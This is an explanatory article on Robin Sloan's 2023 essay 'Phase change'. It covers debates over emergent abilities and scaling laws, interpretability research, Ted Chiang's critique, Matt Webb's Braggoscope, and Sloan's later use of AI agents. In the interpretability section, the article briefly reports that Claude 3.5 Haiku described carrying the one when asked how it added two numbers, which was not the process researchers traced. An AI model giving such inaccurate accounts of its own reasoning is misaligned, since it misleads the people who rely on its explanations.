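# Robin Sloan's 2023 essay "Phase change" on large language models

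## The essay and its author in March 2023

*Phase change* is an essay about large language models that the American novelist and programmer Robin Sloan published on his website on 10 March 2023. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had then been open to the public for a little over three months. Sloan thought the sceptics were right to correct the excitement about it, but that they had underrated the technology, because the abilities of these systems had jumped in ways that surprised even the people who built them. He advised each reader to find a question of their own to ask about the technology.

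Four days after the essay was published, OpenAI announced GPT-4. The developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his blog, including its claim of "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Sloan was therefore writing about the earlier GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to programmers since 2020, and the first version of ChatGPT.

### Language models and prompts

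A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. *Making Writing Harder* (Booten, 2021) gives a small example in which a model starts with the letters "There once wa", picks "s" as the most likely next character, adds it, and predicts again from the longer string. Repeating this enough times produces a sentence, then a page. GPT-3 works the same way, but it predicts pieces of words instead of single letters and was trained on far more text.

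The prompt is the text a person supplies at the start. It can include instructions as well as material, because the most likely continuation of a request followed by a document is often what the person requested.

In ChatGPT this takes the form of a conversation, in which a person types, reads the reply and types again. A programmer can also call a model from inside another program. OpenAI (2020) introduced its service for this as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface, in contrast to AI systems built for a single use. The programmer writes a prompt once, with a gap that the software fills with new material each time. The software then sends the whole prompt to the model and passes the reply to the next step, and nobody needs to read anything in between. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3,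 which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That was about twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, which made language models famous.

Sloan's essay opens with a prompt that Matt Webb, a British designer and writer, wrote for GPT-3. Webb had built the Braggoscope, a site for exploring the archive of the BBC radio show *In Our Time*. In the prompt, he tells GPT-3 to extract each episode's description and guests, add a Dewey Decimal code, and return the result as JSON, a data format that other software can read. The episode notes follow, and the prompt ends with "Valid JSON:" so that the most likely continuation is the data itself. GPT-3 mostly returns that data, though according to Braggoscope's *About* page, the output often needs fixing.

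### Sloan's experiments before the essay

Sloan is best known for *Mr. Penumbra's 24-Hour Bookstore* (2012), a novel whose plot centres on a fictional Google. *Sourdough* followed in 2017 and *Moonbound* in 2024. Before the novels, he worked at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, then at the television channel Current TV, and at Twitter in 2010 and 2011. He also programs, and in *About Robin* he describes himself as the programming equivalent of "a home cook". He helps run Fat Gold, a small olive oil company in California.

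In May 2016 Sloan released a plugin for a text editor that completed his sentences. In *Writing with the machine*, he described it as a combination of two ready-made parts: a small neural network that generated text character by character, and an editor that programmers could extend. He trained the network on about 150 megabytes of text from *Galaxy* and *IF*, two old science fiction magazines, with the scanning errors and advertisements left in. When he pressed the tab key, the network continued his text. He compared it to having "a deranged but very well-read parrot on your shoulder". He said the aim was to make writing harder and the results stranger, and he did not want an editor that would write for him.

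Booten recounts a 2017 demonstration in which Sloan typed that a creature "was enormous, with", cycled through the network's suggestions, and kept "a black box of human hair which was his face". The audience laughed. Booten explains that this might help a writer because the suggestions were grammatical enough to fit but odd enough to force the story in a new direction. A better predictor would have given Sloan what he was going to write anyway.

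In 2016, Sloan built a computer to train language models. It trained them overnight, and in his lab notebook, *Dragoncatcher* (2026), he recalls checking in the morning how far the prediction error had fallen and generating some sample lines. By 2018, Boing Boing reported, he had added old *Wired* articles, novels by John Steinbeck and Joan Didion, and the poetry of Johnny Cash to the training text, and was using the system mid-sentence as he drafted his next novel.

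Sloan tried a much stronger model in 2022, when Google invited him and 12 other professional writers to its *Wordcraft Writers Workshop*. They wrote stories in an editor powered by LaMDA, Google's large language model. Sloan planned a locked-room mystery in which he would play the criminal and the model would play the detective, making deductions from clues in the text. This failed within paragraphs. The model recognised the genre and produced its stock phrases, but it could not follow what was happening. He fell back on a story that needed a long list of grisly deaths, which the model readily supplied once he had given it examples. In *Author's note* (2022), Sloan wrote that the AI "did not make a useful or pleasant writing partner". He added that, although he knew how fast the field was moving, he did not expect a model to be able to play his detective any time soon.

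Sloan was no more enthusiastic about language models in the weeks before the essay. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quoted him on 1 February as saying that such systems raise expectations and then reveal, in countless small ways, that there is "no idea what's going on" inside them. On 25 February, in *Buoyed by the flood* (2023), Sloan compared using ChatGPT with searching the web for a telescope to buy. ChatGPT fluently and confidently named three models, much as a shop assistant might, but he preferred the thirty he could find himself, with their obsessive reviews. He wrote that the chatbots had fluency, "but nothing that could be called integrity".

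Sloan had been one of the sceptics himself, based on seven years of practice. Two weeks later, he told them that they had not gone far enough.

### The argument in its own order

Sloan published "Phase change" in his lab newsletter, an occasional mailing on computing topics that were "simply too nerdy" for his main newsletter, according to a description quoted in Mann's *Robin Sloan's Lab Newsletter*. He usually covered its two running subjects, the web and AI, in separate halves of a letter, but Webb's project let him join them.

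Sloan had already recommended the Braggoscope to his general readers that week, in *How the ring got good* (2023). In the essay he discusses its technique. He suggests that chat gets the attention, but that the real work of language models may be transforming text. Webb had called GPT-3 a "universal coupling", meaning that it can connect pieces of software that share no format. Sloan applies this idea to protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange messages. HTTP, the protocol for web pages, is already close to plain language, and a person can type a simple request by hand. Sloan speculates that future protocols could be entirely in plain language, and that a reader's language model could send a writer's model a question about what he has been up to lately. He says of this idea, "I like this because I hate it."

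In the middle of the essay, that discomfort leads Sloan to look for an "appropriate stance" towards the models. He starts with what he calls critical deflation, or criticism that corrects the hype. His examples come from an episode of KQED Forum, a San Francisco public radio programme, which Willison dates to 3 March in his blog entry *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots* (2023). KQED listed the guests as Willison, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, and Claire Leibowicz, who led work on AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI. Chiang had just compared ChatGPT to a lossy copy of the web in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). Sloan calls this kind of correction useful but says it falls far short as an evaluation. He argues that critics who demand humility from engineers should match that humility with imagination.

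The label doesn't quite fit the people. Willison had recommended the Braggoscope more than three weeks before Sloan's essay, in *Browse the BBC In Our Time archive by Dewey decimal code* (2023), and had highlighted Webb's remark that programming with these tools brought tears to his eyes. Deflation better describes a kind of remark than a group of people, since one person can deflate a claim about chatbots and build something with GPT-3 on the same day.

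Sloan thinks deflation falls short because the abilities of language models often surprised their makers, whereas personal computers and the iPhone did roughly what their makers designed them to do. He describes engineers probing their own creations as a biologist might probe a laboratory mouse, and says that nobody, at any level of theory or practice, knows how the models do what they do. In his account, making the models larger and training them on more text had worked better than it should have, and along the way their abilities had changed as abruptly as water freezing, which are the phase changes of the title. He makes this argument in a few short paragraphs, without figures, and much of the essay depends on it.

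Sloan also describes using a ChatGPT-powered bot with a simple personality that a friend had added to a Discord group chat. The members spent their time goading it into absurdities. It wrote poems, film scenes, and small programs, though the programs did not always run. Sloan found it much more fun in company than alone. He calls himself deeply ambivalent, in what he takes to be the word's original sense, "thinking many things at once". He saw the bot's limits clearly and was also stunned by its range.

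Sloan infers from the past jumps that more will probably come, and that no one can say what they will make possible. In November he had still been willing to predict that a model able to follow an evolving story was not close. By March he had given up that sort of prediction, though his opinion of what the models could do for him had hardly changed.

The last stance is that of Jack Clark, a former journalist who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and then Anthropic. Sloan reports Clark's warning that AI is the biggest thing going and that everyone should brace for weird times. Sloan concedes that Clark is no longer a disinterested observer but trusts him because he finds him "deeply grounded and moral". That is weak support for a reader who does not know Clark, and Sloan offers it only as his own reason.

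He spends the rest of the essay asking what bracing would involve. He wonders what he could do with a "universal function", a tool that follows plain-language instructions to turn almost any X into almost any Y. He considers this for the olive oil company and answers "nothing much". The exercise still calms him, because it replaces "abstract dread" about AI with a practical question. He then reprints a very short story by Clark, set in 2034, about a part of the internet that admits only humans, and wonders whether people will start to want such places.

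Sloan closes by advising readers to stop chasing "the ball of AI around the field", always a step behind, and to form a question that matters to them. They might ask whether this kind of ability, extrapolated forward, would be useful in their work, what protocol they could build around plain language, or, borrowing an older question of Sloan's, what they want from the internet.

### Turning an anxiety into a question

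Sloan had first asked that last question near the end of 2021, fed up with social media. His answer, recorded in *Specifying Spring '83*, was that he wanted to follow interesting people in a simple, expressive and predictable way, whether they posted a thought every day or an art project every two years. Nothing available suited him, because Twitter's timeline favoured whoever talked most, RSS feeds stripped away the look of a page, and email seemed to him a retreat. So he designed his own protocol and named it Spring '83, after the season when the internet pioneer Jon Postel published the rules for a service that only sent a short quotation to anyone who connected and then closed the connection.

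Sloan explains the design in *Specifying Spring '83* (2022). Each publisher keeps one "board", a web page fragment of at most 2,217 bytes, and can replace it at any time. Readers see all the boards they follow laid out together, and each board keeps its place no matter when it was last changed. The protocol has no likes, replies, notifications or visitor counts. Every board has a cryptographic signature, so any server can pass it along and the reader's software can still check who made it.

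Sloan circulated the idea in June 2022, and over the summer people built software for it and used it. It worked, but it was plainly never going to replace Twitter, which Sloan did not mind. He recommended that anyone dissatisfied with the internet spend a few evenings imagining something new and describing it clearly. He thought they didn't need to build it or even publish the description, because the useful part was the effort of saying what they wanted.

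Sloan's notes from that summer suggest he was underselling the value of building the network. He learned that people badly want to mention one another, and that they improvised ways to do it when the system had no such feature. He also learned that a network designed to be calm is easy to forget, and he forgot his for days at a time. Hosting the boards of 40 or 50 friendly strangers caused him "incredible stress", though none of them posted anything unpleasant. His first description included none of this. Sloan worked out what he wanted by asking the question, but he didn't find out what living with the result would be like until other people used it.

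The olive oil exercise in "Phase change" stops at the first of those stages. It is a thought experiment about one business, run by someone who already knew he wanted to answer his customers himself. That is enough to calm a person and perhaps to decide what to try next, but it gives little guidance about what the same tool would do when other people use it.

In January 2026 Sloan repeated his advice about inventing protocols, this time for AI systems, and noted in *New protocols for AI* (2026) that a person could now give a fantasy specification to an AI coding agent and tell it to implement it.

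## Do language models' abilities jump, and does anyone understand them?

Sloan's argument against the critics relies on the factual claims that language models' abilities jump as the models grow and that nobody knows how the models work. The critics also had a good case, and Ted Chiang had set out most of it in *The New Yorker* a month before Sloan's essay.

### A blurry copy of the web

Chiang begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 it copied the plan of a house with three rooms of different sizes, and in the copy all three rooms were labelled 14.13 square metres. The machine saved space by storing a single image for parts of the page that looked alike, and it had used one image for all three labels. The copied labels were sharp, so there was no blur to warn the reader that they might be wrong.

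Chiang thinks of ChatGPT as a copy of the web with the same fault. He imagines someone compressing all the web's text to one per cent of its size by keeping statistical regularities and discarding the exact words. A program that answers questions from this compressed text has to fill in what is missing, so it will often make things up, and its inventions will read as smoothly as the facts. ChatGPT also looks cleverer because it can't quote the exact words, just as a student who restates a lesson in her own words seems to have understood it.

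He then asks whether compression could amount to understanding. The most compact way to store a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator instead, so a program that compressed text well enough might have to understand its subject. GPT-3 had not managed this with arithmetic. It nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits its accuracy fell to ten per cent. Its errors suggested that it did not carry the one, although the web has plenty of explanations of how to do so.

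Willison, another guest on the KQED programme, had called the analogy "brilliant". According to KQED's description of the programme, people struggle to imagine anything mastering their language "without tremendous intelligence". If so, fluency will impress them more than it should. Chiang still held his view in November 2023, when, according to GeekWire, he told a Seattle audience that he felt "confident that they're not thinking".

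Sloan could accept all of this as a description of the models of early 2023. When he asked critics for imagination, he was thinking of the next models, which he expected to bring more jumps. Those jumps could stop, but Chiang's main evidence was a failure at arithmetic, and that kind of evidence quickly goes out of date as models improve.

Sloan's own fiction had dated in the same way. His novel *Sourdough* emphasizes a robot arm's inability to crack an egg as gracefully as a cook. By 2026, a company in Palo Alto was showing robot arms that cracked eggs, Sloan said in *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, the first episode of a KQED podcast he hosts with Alexis Madrigal.

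Chiang had said he would give up his analogy if a model's output was good enough to train new models. He thought this would probably need a major breakthrough, and he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's text out of the training data for GPT-4. Thirteen months after the essay, in *At home in high-dimensional space* (2024), Sloan described developers training models on synthetic data, some of which came from other models. That counts against the analogy, though perhaps less than it seems to, because Sloan thought the developers were desperate for data, and they might have used it even if its quality was poor. Models also still invent facts, and in *April thoughts* (2026) Sloan wrote that he noticed some a few times a week.

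### Smooth error and sudden scores

Sloan used "phase change" to mean a sudden jump in ability. The essay's separate comparison with the web of the mid-1990s comes from Matt Webb, who was talking about how much easier it would become to make software.

Sloan also called the returns to scale "exponential and nonlinear", meaning the gains from larger models and more training text. The best-known measurement from before the essay does not support "exponential". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, as long as data and computing power did not run short, prediction error fell as a power of size:

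error ∝ size^(−0.076)

A model ten times larger therefore has about 16 per cent less error. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 16 per cent, and halving the error takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The curve is nonlinear, but it shows diminishing returns and has no jumps.

Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, though, so it can fall smoothly even when particular abilities don't improve smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities they called emergent. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ..." and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words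 and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Scores on such tasks stayed at chance level until models reached a certain size, then climbed. Sloan cites no research for his "widely observed" phase changes, but he probably had results like these in mind.

Soon after the essay, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an all-or-nothing score can leap while the probability of each correct token, the piece of a word that a model predicts, rises along a smooth curve. Suppose that an answer counts only if every token in it is right, and that each token has the same independent chance of being right:

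| Chance that each token is right | Ten-token answer entirely right | Fifty-token answer entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Someone who looked only at the fifty-token answers would see three nearly useless models and a fourth that was suddenly competent. Chiang's arithmetic figures allow a similar reading. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 63 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right ten per cent of the time. Chiang's point about carrying the one would stand, but the ten per cent score would make GPT-3 look further from success than it was.

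### The jumps that survive better scoring

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones before claiming that an ability has emerged, and then looking for changes inside the model. Some jumps pass these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

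One reason is chance, because training is expensive and researchers usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher with only one run per size would see failures and then a success, and might think there was a threshold at that size. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score, so the scoring had not created them.

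They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 80 times they reset its last part and retrained it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When a tenth of the mixture came from MMLU, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so the jump was real, but much of it consisted of learning that format.

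In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps within the training of individual models. They used Pythia, a set of small open models with saved copies from throughout training, and gave each model a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. In the training run they show in detail, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some smaller ones never did.

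Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. Some heads had begun to attend to the previous token, and others to the text that needed copying. When the researchers took the attention patterns from just after the jump and applied them to the version of the model from just before it, most of the missing ability appeared.

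These are small models and narrow tasks, and progress on broad exams looks smoother. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of two sets of leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Both findings can be true. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many small skills, each abruptly, but at different times because some are common in the training text and others rare. In this theory, the jumps add up to a smooth curve. A broad exam would smooth them in the same way because it draws on many skills at once.

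Sloan's conclusion, that nobody can say what might suddenly become possible, depends more on whether people can predict the jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reported in 2025 that most individual tasks follow no predictable scaling law. Forecasts have improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that was trained on the records of existing models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 per cent. Barez and colleagues describe another method, which trains small models directly on a task to predict whether the ability will appear in models with up to four times the computing power. Both methods need a specific task to start from, so they are little help in predicting abilities that nobody has thought of testing.

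Language models' abilities had clearly grown enormously by late 2026. GPT-3 failed at five-digit sums, and in November 2026 Sloan (2026) was urging his readers to open Levent Alpöge's note announcing his AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These two points, more than three years apart, do not show whether the growth was abrupt. Sloan's argument does not require that it was. If models improve a great deal, even in small steps, and forecasts are poor, then a list of what they cannot do today is a bad guide to the future.

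### How much researchers can explain

Sloan's claim that no one knew how language models work was a little too strong even in March 2023. The year before, Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the C that followed the first A B and makes C more likely to come next.

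According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson's team tested whether these heads caused the wider improvement in using context that appeared at the same time. The team changed the models' design so that the mechanism could form more easily. The improvement then came earlier in deeper models, and it also appeared in single-layer models, which otherwise never showed it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combined, they gave 95. Schoolchildren don't learn to add this way, but the model was also doing more than imperfectly recalling a sum that someone had once posted. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying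 the one, as taught in school, rather than the process they had traced.

These few mechanisms explain only a small part of what a model does. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and many behaviours still have no explanation. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in that reproduces the original's internal activity, but they cannot be sure that it reaches its answers in the same way. Building one kind of stand-in for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, which makes it impractical for the largest models. Even a successful study may leave several explanations that fit the same behaviour.

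In *Where is it like to be a language model?* (2026), Sloan is more exact about where the mystery lies. He writes out the short program that runs a model and marks the one line that isn't ordinary software. That line is the forward pass, which uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

His comparison with biology has become common among researchers. Futurism quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic calling the work "a biological type of analysis". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares a model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. *Interpretability through two lenses* says the analogy is now a trope, and recommends that researchers also look for general laws, as physicists do.

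The comparison is right that training produced the mechanisms and no engineer wrote them, but it understates the tools available for studying them. A biologist cannot record every signal in a mouse's brain, or return the mouse to an earlier state while keeping part of its current brain. Baherwani and colleagues did roughly the latter with Pythia, putting part of a later version of the model into an earlier one.

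### Newitz's objection

Annalee Newitz, a journalist and novelist, was the guest on that first podcast episode in 2026. Sloan called language models "as much organic as engineered", and Madrigal said that even the people working on them did not fully understand them. Newitz was unimpressed, and pointed out that people say the same of Microsoft's products because thousands of engineers contribute to them. "No one person understands Windows," Newitz said, and the same goes for a big video game.

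The comparison with Windows is a good answer to anyone who treats the mystery as a sign of something profound, since people live comfortably with a lot of machinery that no individual understands. But the comparison is imperfect, because many people together do understand Windows. Someone wrote each part for a reason, and another engineer can read the code. Nobody wrote the mechanisms inside a language model, so even the combined knowledge of everyone at the company that built it would leave most of them unexplained. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

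The difference has practical effects. In October 2026 Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model about two months old, and redirected all the software that used it to version 3.8. Sloan asked how Google could know that nothing had broken, since people used the old model for more purposes than anyone could list. Windows updates break things too, but an engineer can look for the lines of code responsible.

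Newitz then suggested that models may produce language so easily because language was never what made people special. In 2023 KQED had warned listeners against mistaking fluency for intelligence. Newitz was suggesting that they had overrated fluency in people too. Sloan said this would be one of history's great recalibrations, and that he would welcome it.

### Sloan's later writing on what the models are

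In December 2023, Sloan asked *Are language models in hell?* and answered yes. A person can pause and check a sentence against the world, but a language model has only text, without even its typeface or layout, and must produce another token at every step. Although he did not think the models were conscious or could suffer, he thought there was something it is like to be one, as there is for a nematode worm, and this unsettled him. These views are in tension, because many philosophers define consciousness in terms of "what it is like". Sloan used the phrase more loosely, and allowed that it might even apply to a hammer. If he were building AI agents, he would give them more senses, limits on those senses, and a clock that kept running between requests.

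In April 2024 Sloan reused "phase change" in an argument about copyright, disputing the claim, often made by defenders of AI companies, that training a model on books is no different from a novelist learning by reading. He calculated that the training text for Meta's Llama 3 would fill about a hundred million books, while his own reading had taken decades and he published at a rate of roughly one token an hour. At that scale, he wrote, training is "a different activity altogether". Here the phrase refers to a difference in quantity so large that old intuitions fail, and the change need not be sudden.

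In a small experiment in April 2026, Sloan asked models to say in a single token whether their experience was positive or negative. The leading commercial models answered "positive" every time. He could not tell whether this reflected any experience or just trained friendliness, and he found the smaller models' mixed answers more interesting.

He wrote that June, in *The secret of lightness* (2026), "We do not yet understand how to train language models!" He was complaining about their size, since he believes about 30 billion parameters should be enough for a very capable model. He also points out that the scaling laws describe only transformers, the design behind today's leading systems. Another design might respond quite differently to more data and computing power. It is fair to limit Kaplan's curve to transformers, but that does not show that a better design exists.

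On the same day, Sloan played down the idea that language models were a break with the past. In "Phase change", he had set them apart from the personal computer, but in *The story is computers* (2026), he put them in a single line from punch cards through personal computers to AI agents. He argued that they would be much less useful without computers to run the code they write.

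## What Sloan thought the models were good for, and what readers took up

Sloan's main example of a good use for GPT-3 was a clerical job. *In Our Time* had been running on BBC Radio 4 since 1998, and its website had a page for each of nearly a thousand episodes. Software couldn't reliably tell which names on a page belonged to guests, so listeners had no easy way to find every episode with a particular historian. Matt Webb wanted an archive he could explore that way, and in February 2023 he published the Braggoscope.

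### How the Braggoscope worked

Webb's program fetched about 1,000 pages, extracted the facts from each, sorted and compared the episodes, and wrote out the pages of a new site. He found every step straightforward except the extraction. The BBC's notes varied so much in layout that he expected to spend a few days writing fiddly code to catch every way of listing guests, so he gave that step to GPT-3 instead.

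His prompt included a template that named each piece of data and specified its form. Under "guests", for example, GPT-3 had to list each person's name and either an affiliation or the word "null". JSON puts labels, brackets and quotation marks in fixed places, so a single missing bracket can stop the next program from reading any of the reply.

Webb also set GPT-3's temperature to 0. The temperature, T, controls how the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens start at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At 0 the software takes the most likely token every time. This suits data extraction, because a second run over the same page should find the same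 guests. But if the model's most likely Dewey number is wrong, it will keep giving that wrong number.

Webb wrote the integration in 20 minutes, left it running overnight and paid about $30, or roughly three cents a page. Some of the JSON was invalid, so he wrote more code to repair it. Sloan warned that visitors would find "plenty of questionable filing choices". Such mistakes matter little on a hobby site, where a misfiled episode wastes a few minutes of a listener's time.

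Webb added the Dewey numbers as an afterthought, when GPT-3 was already returning descriptions and he wondered whether it could classify the episodes too. To suggest similar episodes, he used another OpenAI service, which turns each description into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program could look for the closest matches. On the Braggoscope site, Webb says he could have done the extraction with ordinary code, but that classifying episodes and finding related ones are ideal jobs for a language model.

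Webb had previously thought of language models as clever autocomplete. Here GPT-3 connected untidy web pages to a database that needed tidy data, so he called it a universal coupling. Sloan took the idea further. In programming, a function takes an input and returns an output, and a programmer normally writes a new one for each job. With GPT-3, Webb only had to change the instructions. Sloan thought this kind of text transformation might be the "real workhorse".

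The Braggoscope is limited evidence for a claim about "just about any X" and "just about any Y". Most of what Webb asked for was already on the page in another form. Sloan acknowledged the gap between this example and the claim, and wrote that it would take "strenuous imagination" to believe the phrase literally.

### The jobs Sloan kept for himself

Sloan thought language models could do "nothing much" for his olive oil company. Most of its work is moving and transforming physical material, which a language model can't do. The obvious exception was customer support, but he wanted to keep doing that himself. He also doubted that a model could do it, because each request was a small puzzle that usually involved checking several systems. Better models might be able to handle these requests, but he would still want to do the work himself.

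When Sloan searched for a telescope two weeks earlier, he had also wanted more than accuracy: he trusted reviewers whose expertise and independence he could judge, and he thought ChatGPT too "slippery" to earn that kind of trust. He expected to learn to do something with such systems over the next decade, but he wrote, "I just don't think it will be 'searching'."

By October 2026 Sloan was using a language model to search. *Dragon Catcher* (Sloan, 2026) describes how he spent five to ten minutes writing a request for a visual history of designs that put text in neat boxes, such as television listings and baseball scores. He gave the request to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps, and told it to look well beyond English sources. He suggested that readers run such requests overnight. The result included the *banzuke*, a printed grid that ranks sumo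 wrestlers, which he was sure he would never have found alone. In 2023 he had complained that ChatGPT offered three telescopes when he wanted thirty. The agent gave him the wider range he had wanted, though he warned that much of the best material isn't online. He would not have used any of the agent's own design ideas, but rejecting them helped him discover what he thought.

Sloan's use of AI for programming changed even faster. By early 2025 he considered programming the clearest case for using language models. *Robin Sloan on AI* (2025), a programmer's response to a later Sloan essay, quotes his view that the technology had already done "profound social good" by opening programming to new groups of people. But in *History rides again* (2025), Sloan said that he would "still rather write the code myself", and three weeks later, in *Eyeballs, not assistants* (2025), he called himself "ice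 cold" on agents.

The following July he was using Anthropic's Claude Fable on his own code. In *Fable is very good*, Sloan (2026) was astonished at how easily it fitted into projects he organises in deliberately odd ways. He thought his prose was still beyond the model's ability, because a paragraph involves many more choices than even a strange piece of code.

Sloan has not described a model doing any of the olive oil company's work, but he has reported a change in how customers find it. In *The new funnel*, Sloan (2026) says that some new subscribers in the first quarter of 2026 explained that Claude had sent them. He also sells printed postcards through his Penumbra Print Shop (Sloan, 2026, *Keep going*), and he commissioned the overnight report on boxes for a line of books and stationery. His answer of "nothing much" seems to still hold for the olive oil company, but no longer for his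 paper goods.

### Computers that talk to each other

Since March 2023, software developers have moved partly towards Sloan's idea of plain-language protocols and partly away from it.

They moved away from it where programs depend on a model's reply. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which makes a model follow a format the programmer supplies. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. The JSON is valid unless the reply stops early or the model refuses the request. Webb would not have needed his repair code, though the Dewey number in the JSON could still be wrong.

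Protocols for agents mix plain language with rigid formats. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024. A program that supports MCP gives the model a list of tools, such as a calendar search, with a plain-language description of each and a strict format for its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, but the messages, including the descriptions, are in JSON.

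The *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a chart from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, arranges these protocols like upgrades in a video game. In February 2026 it showed MCP as widely adopted and placed an "Agent Lingua Franca", which sounds closest to Sloan's idea, among technologies that did not exist yet but might make sense later. Its maker describes the chart as a whiteboard sketch, so its predictions are one informed person's guess.

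Sloan's own taste had shifted by January 2026. In 2023 he had liked HTTP because it was almost plain language, but now he praised it for being "persnickety" and wanted protocols for AI to be just as opinionated. He thought HTTP's demands and limitations had been productive. Sloan was responding to questions from the writer Tina He, including how an agent could prove that its request represented a person's wishes. Free-form text is poor evidence of that, because any program can write "Robin asked me to do this". Sloan's own protocol, Spring '83, had dealt with a simpler version of the problem by requiring a cryptographic signature.

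He also worried that the AI industry was far more centralised than the computer industry had been when the internet began. A few companies could set the rules among themselves, and he hoped that good, strange protocols might help weaken their control.

The best evidence for Sloan's 2023 prediction comes from software installation. In November 2026, he compared two web pages. On the older one, for PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, a programmer selects an operating system and a few other options and gets the exact command to type. The newer page, for a library of interface parts, also has a grid of options, but it produces a prompt to paste into a conversation with an AI agent, which does the installation. Sloan joked that a company could sell software on a $10 postcard, which the buyer would photograph and show to an agent.

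He wrote that nobody had predicted anything like this even five years before, though his own essay, from less than four years before, had come fairly close. In the installation example, though, a person still carries the message. In another case from the same month, the developer Charlie Cheever asked people trying his new programming system to have their agents send him "diaries" about using it. The agents would send ordinary prose directly to another computer, though a human might well read it.

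### Systems that "speak GPT"

Sloan also predicted that his customer support puzzles would change to suit the models long before a model could solve them with the tools he used. The systems involved would come to "speak GPT".

Companies have begun to make changes of this kind, and they have a commercial reason to. Steve Krouse said that AI had referred most of the customers behind the growth in July 2026 of Val Town, his service for running small programs. In *The new funnel, part 2*, Sloan (2026) assumed that consultants were already selling advice on how to appeal to chatbots. He thought the sensible part of that advice would be to publish clear documentation in simple text formats that models handle well.

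In 2023 Sloan imagined a model answering customer support questions, but he did not foresee customers using models to write their messages. Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter service Buttondown, found his customers doing this. His staff might spend half an hour on a careful answer to a complicated question and get a machine-written reply, which Duke called demoralising. Sloan insists on answering customers personally, but they can still use a model to write to him without asking.

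Sloan's own trade, olive oil, has an older example of work changing to suit a machine. De Deyne (2026), in *Flood Fill vs the Magic Circle*, quotes him on mechanical olive harvesters, which drive over trees planted in long, hedge-like rows. The machines are cheaper than picking by hand and deliver fruit in better condition, but only a handful of olive varieties tolerate such close planting. Growers planted those few in huge numbers, which changed the flavour of the world's olive oil. The passage comes from Sloan (2026), *Flood fill vs. the magic circle*, an essay that compares AI automation to the paint-bucket tool in an image editor, whose colour spreads until it reaches an unbroken line.

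The timing in Sloan's prediction is harder to judge. He expected systems to change well before the models could handle them unchanged. Yet Fable adapted to his eccentric code without his having to tidy it first. In programming, at least, models have become much better at adapting to the way people work. He has not said whether he has tried one on his support requests, which was his original test.

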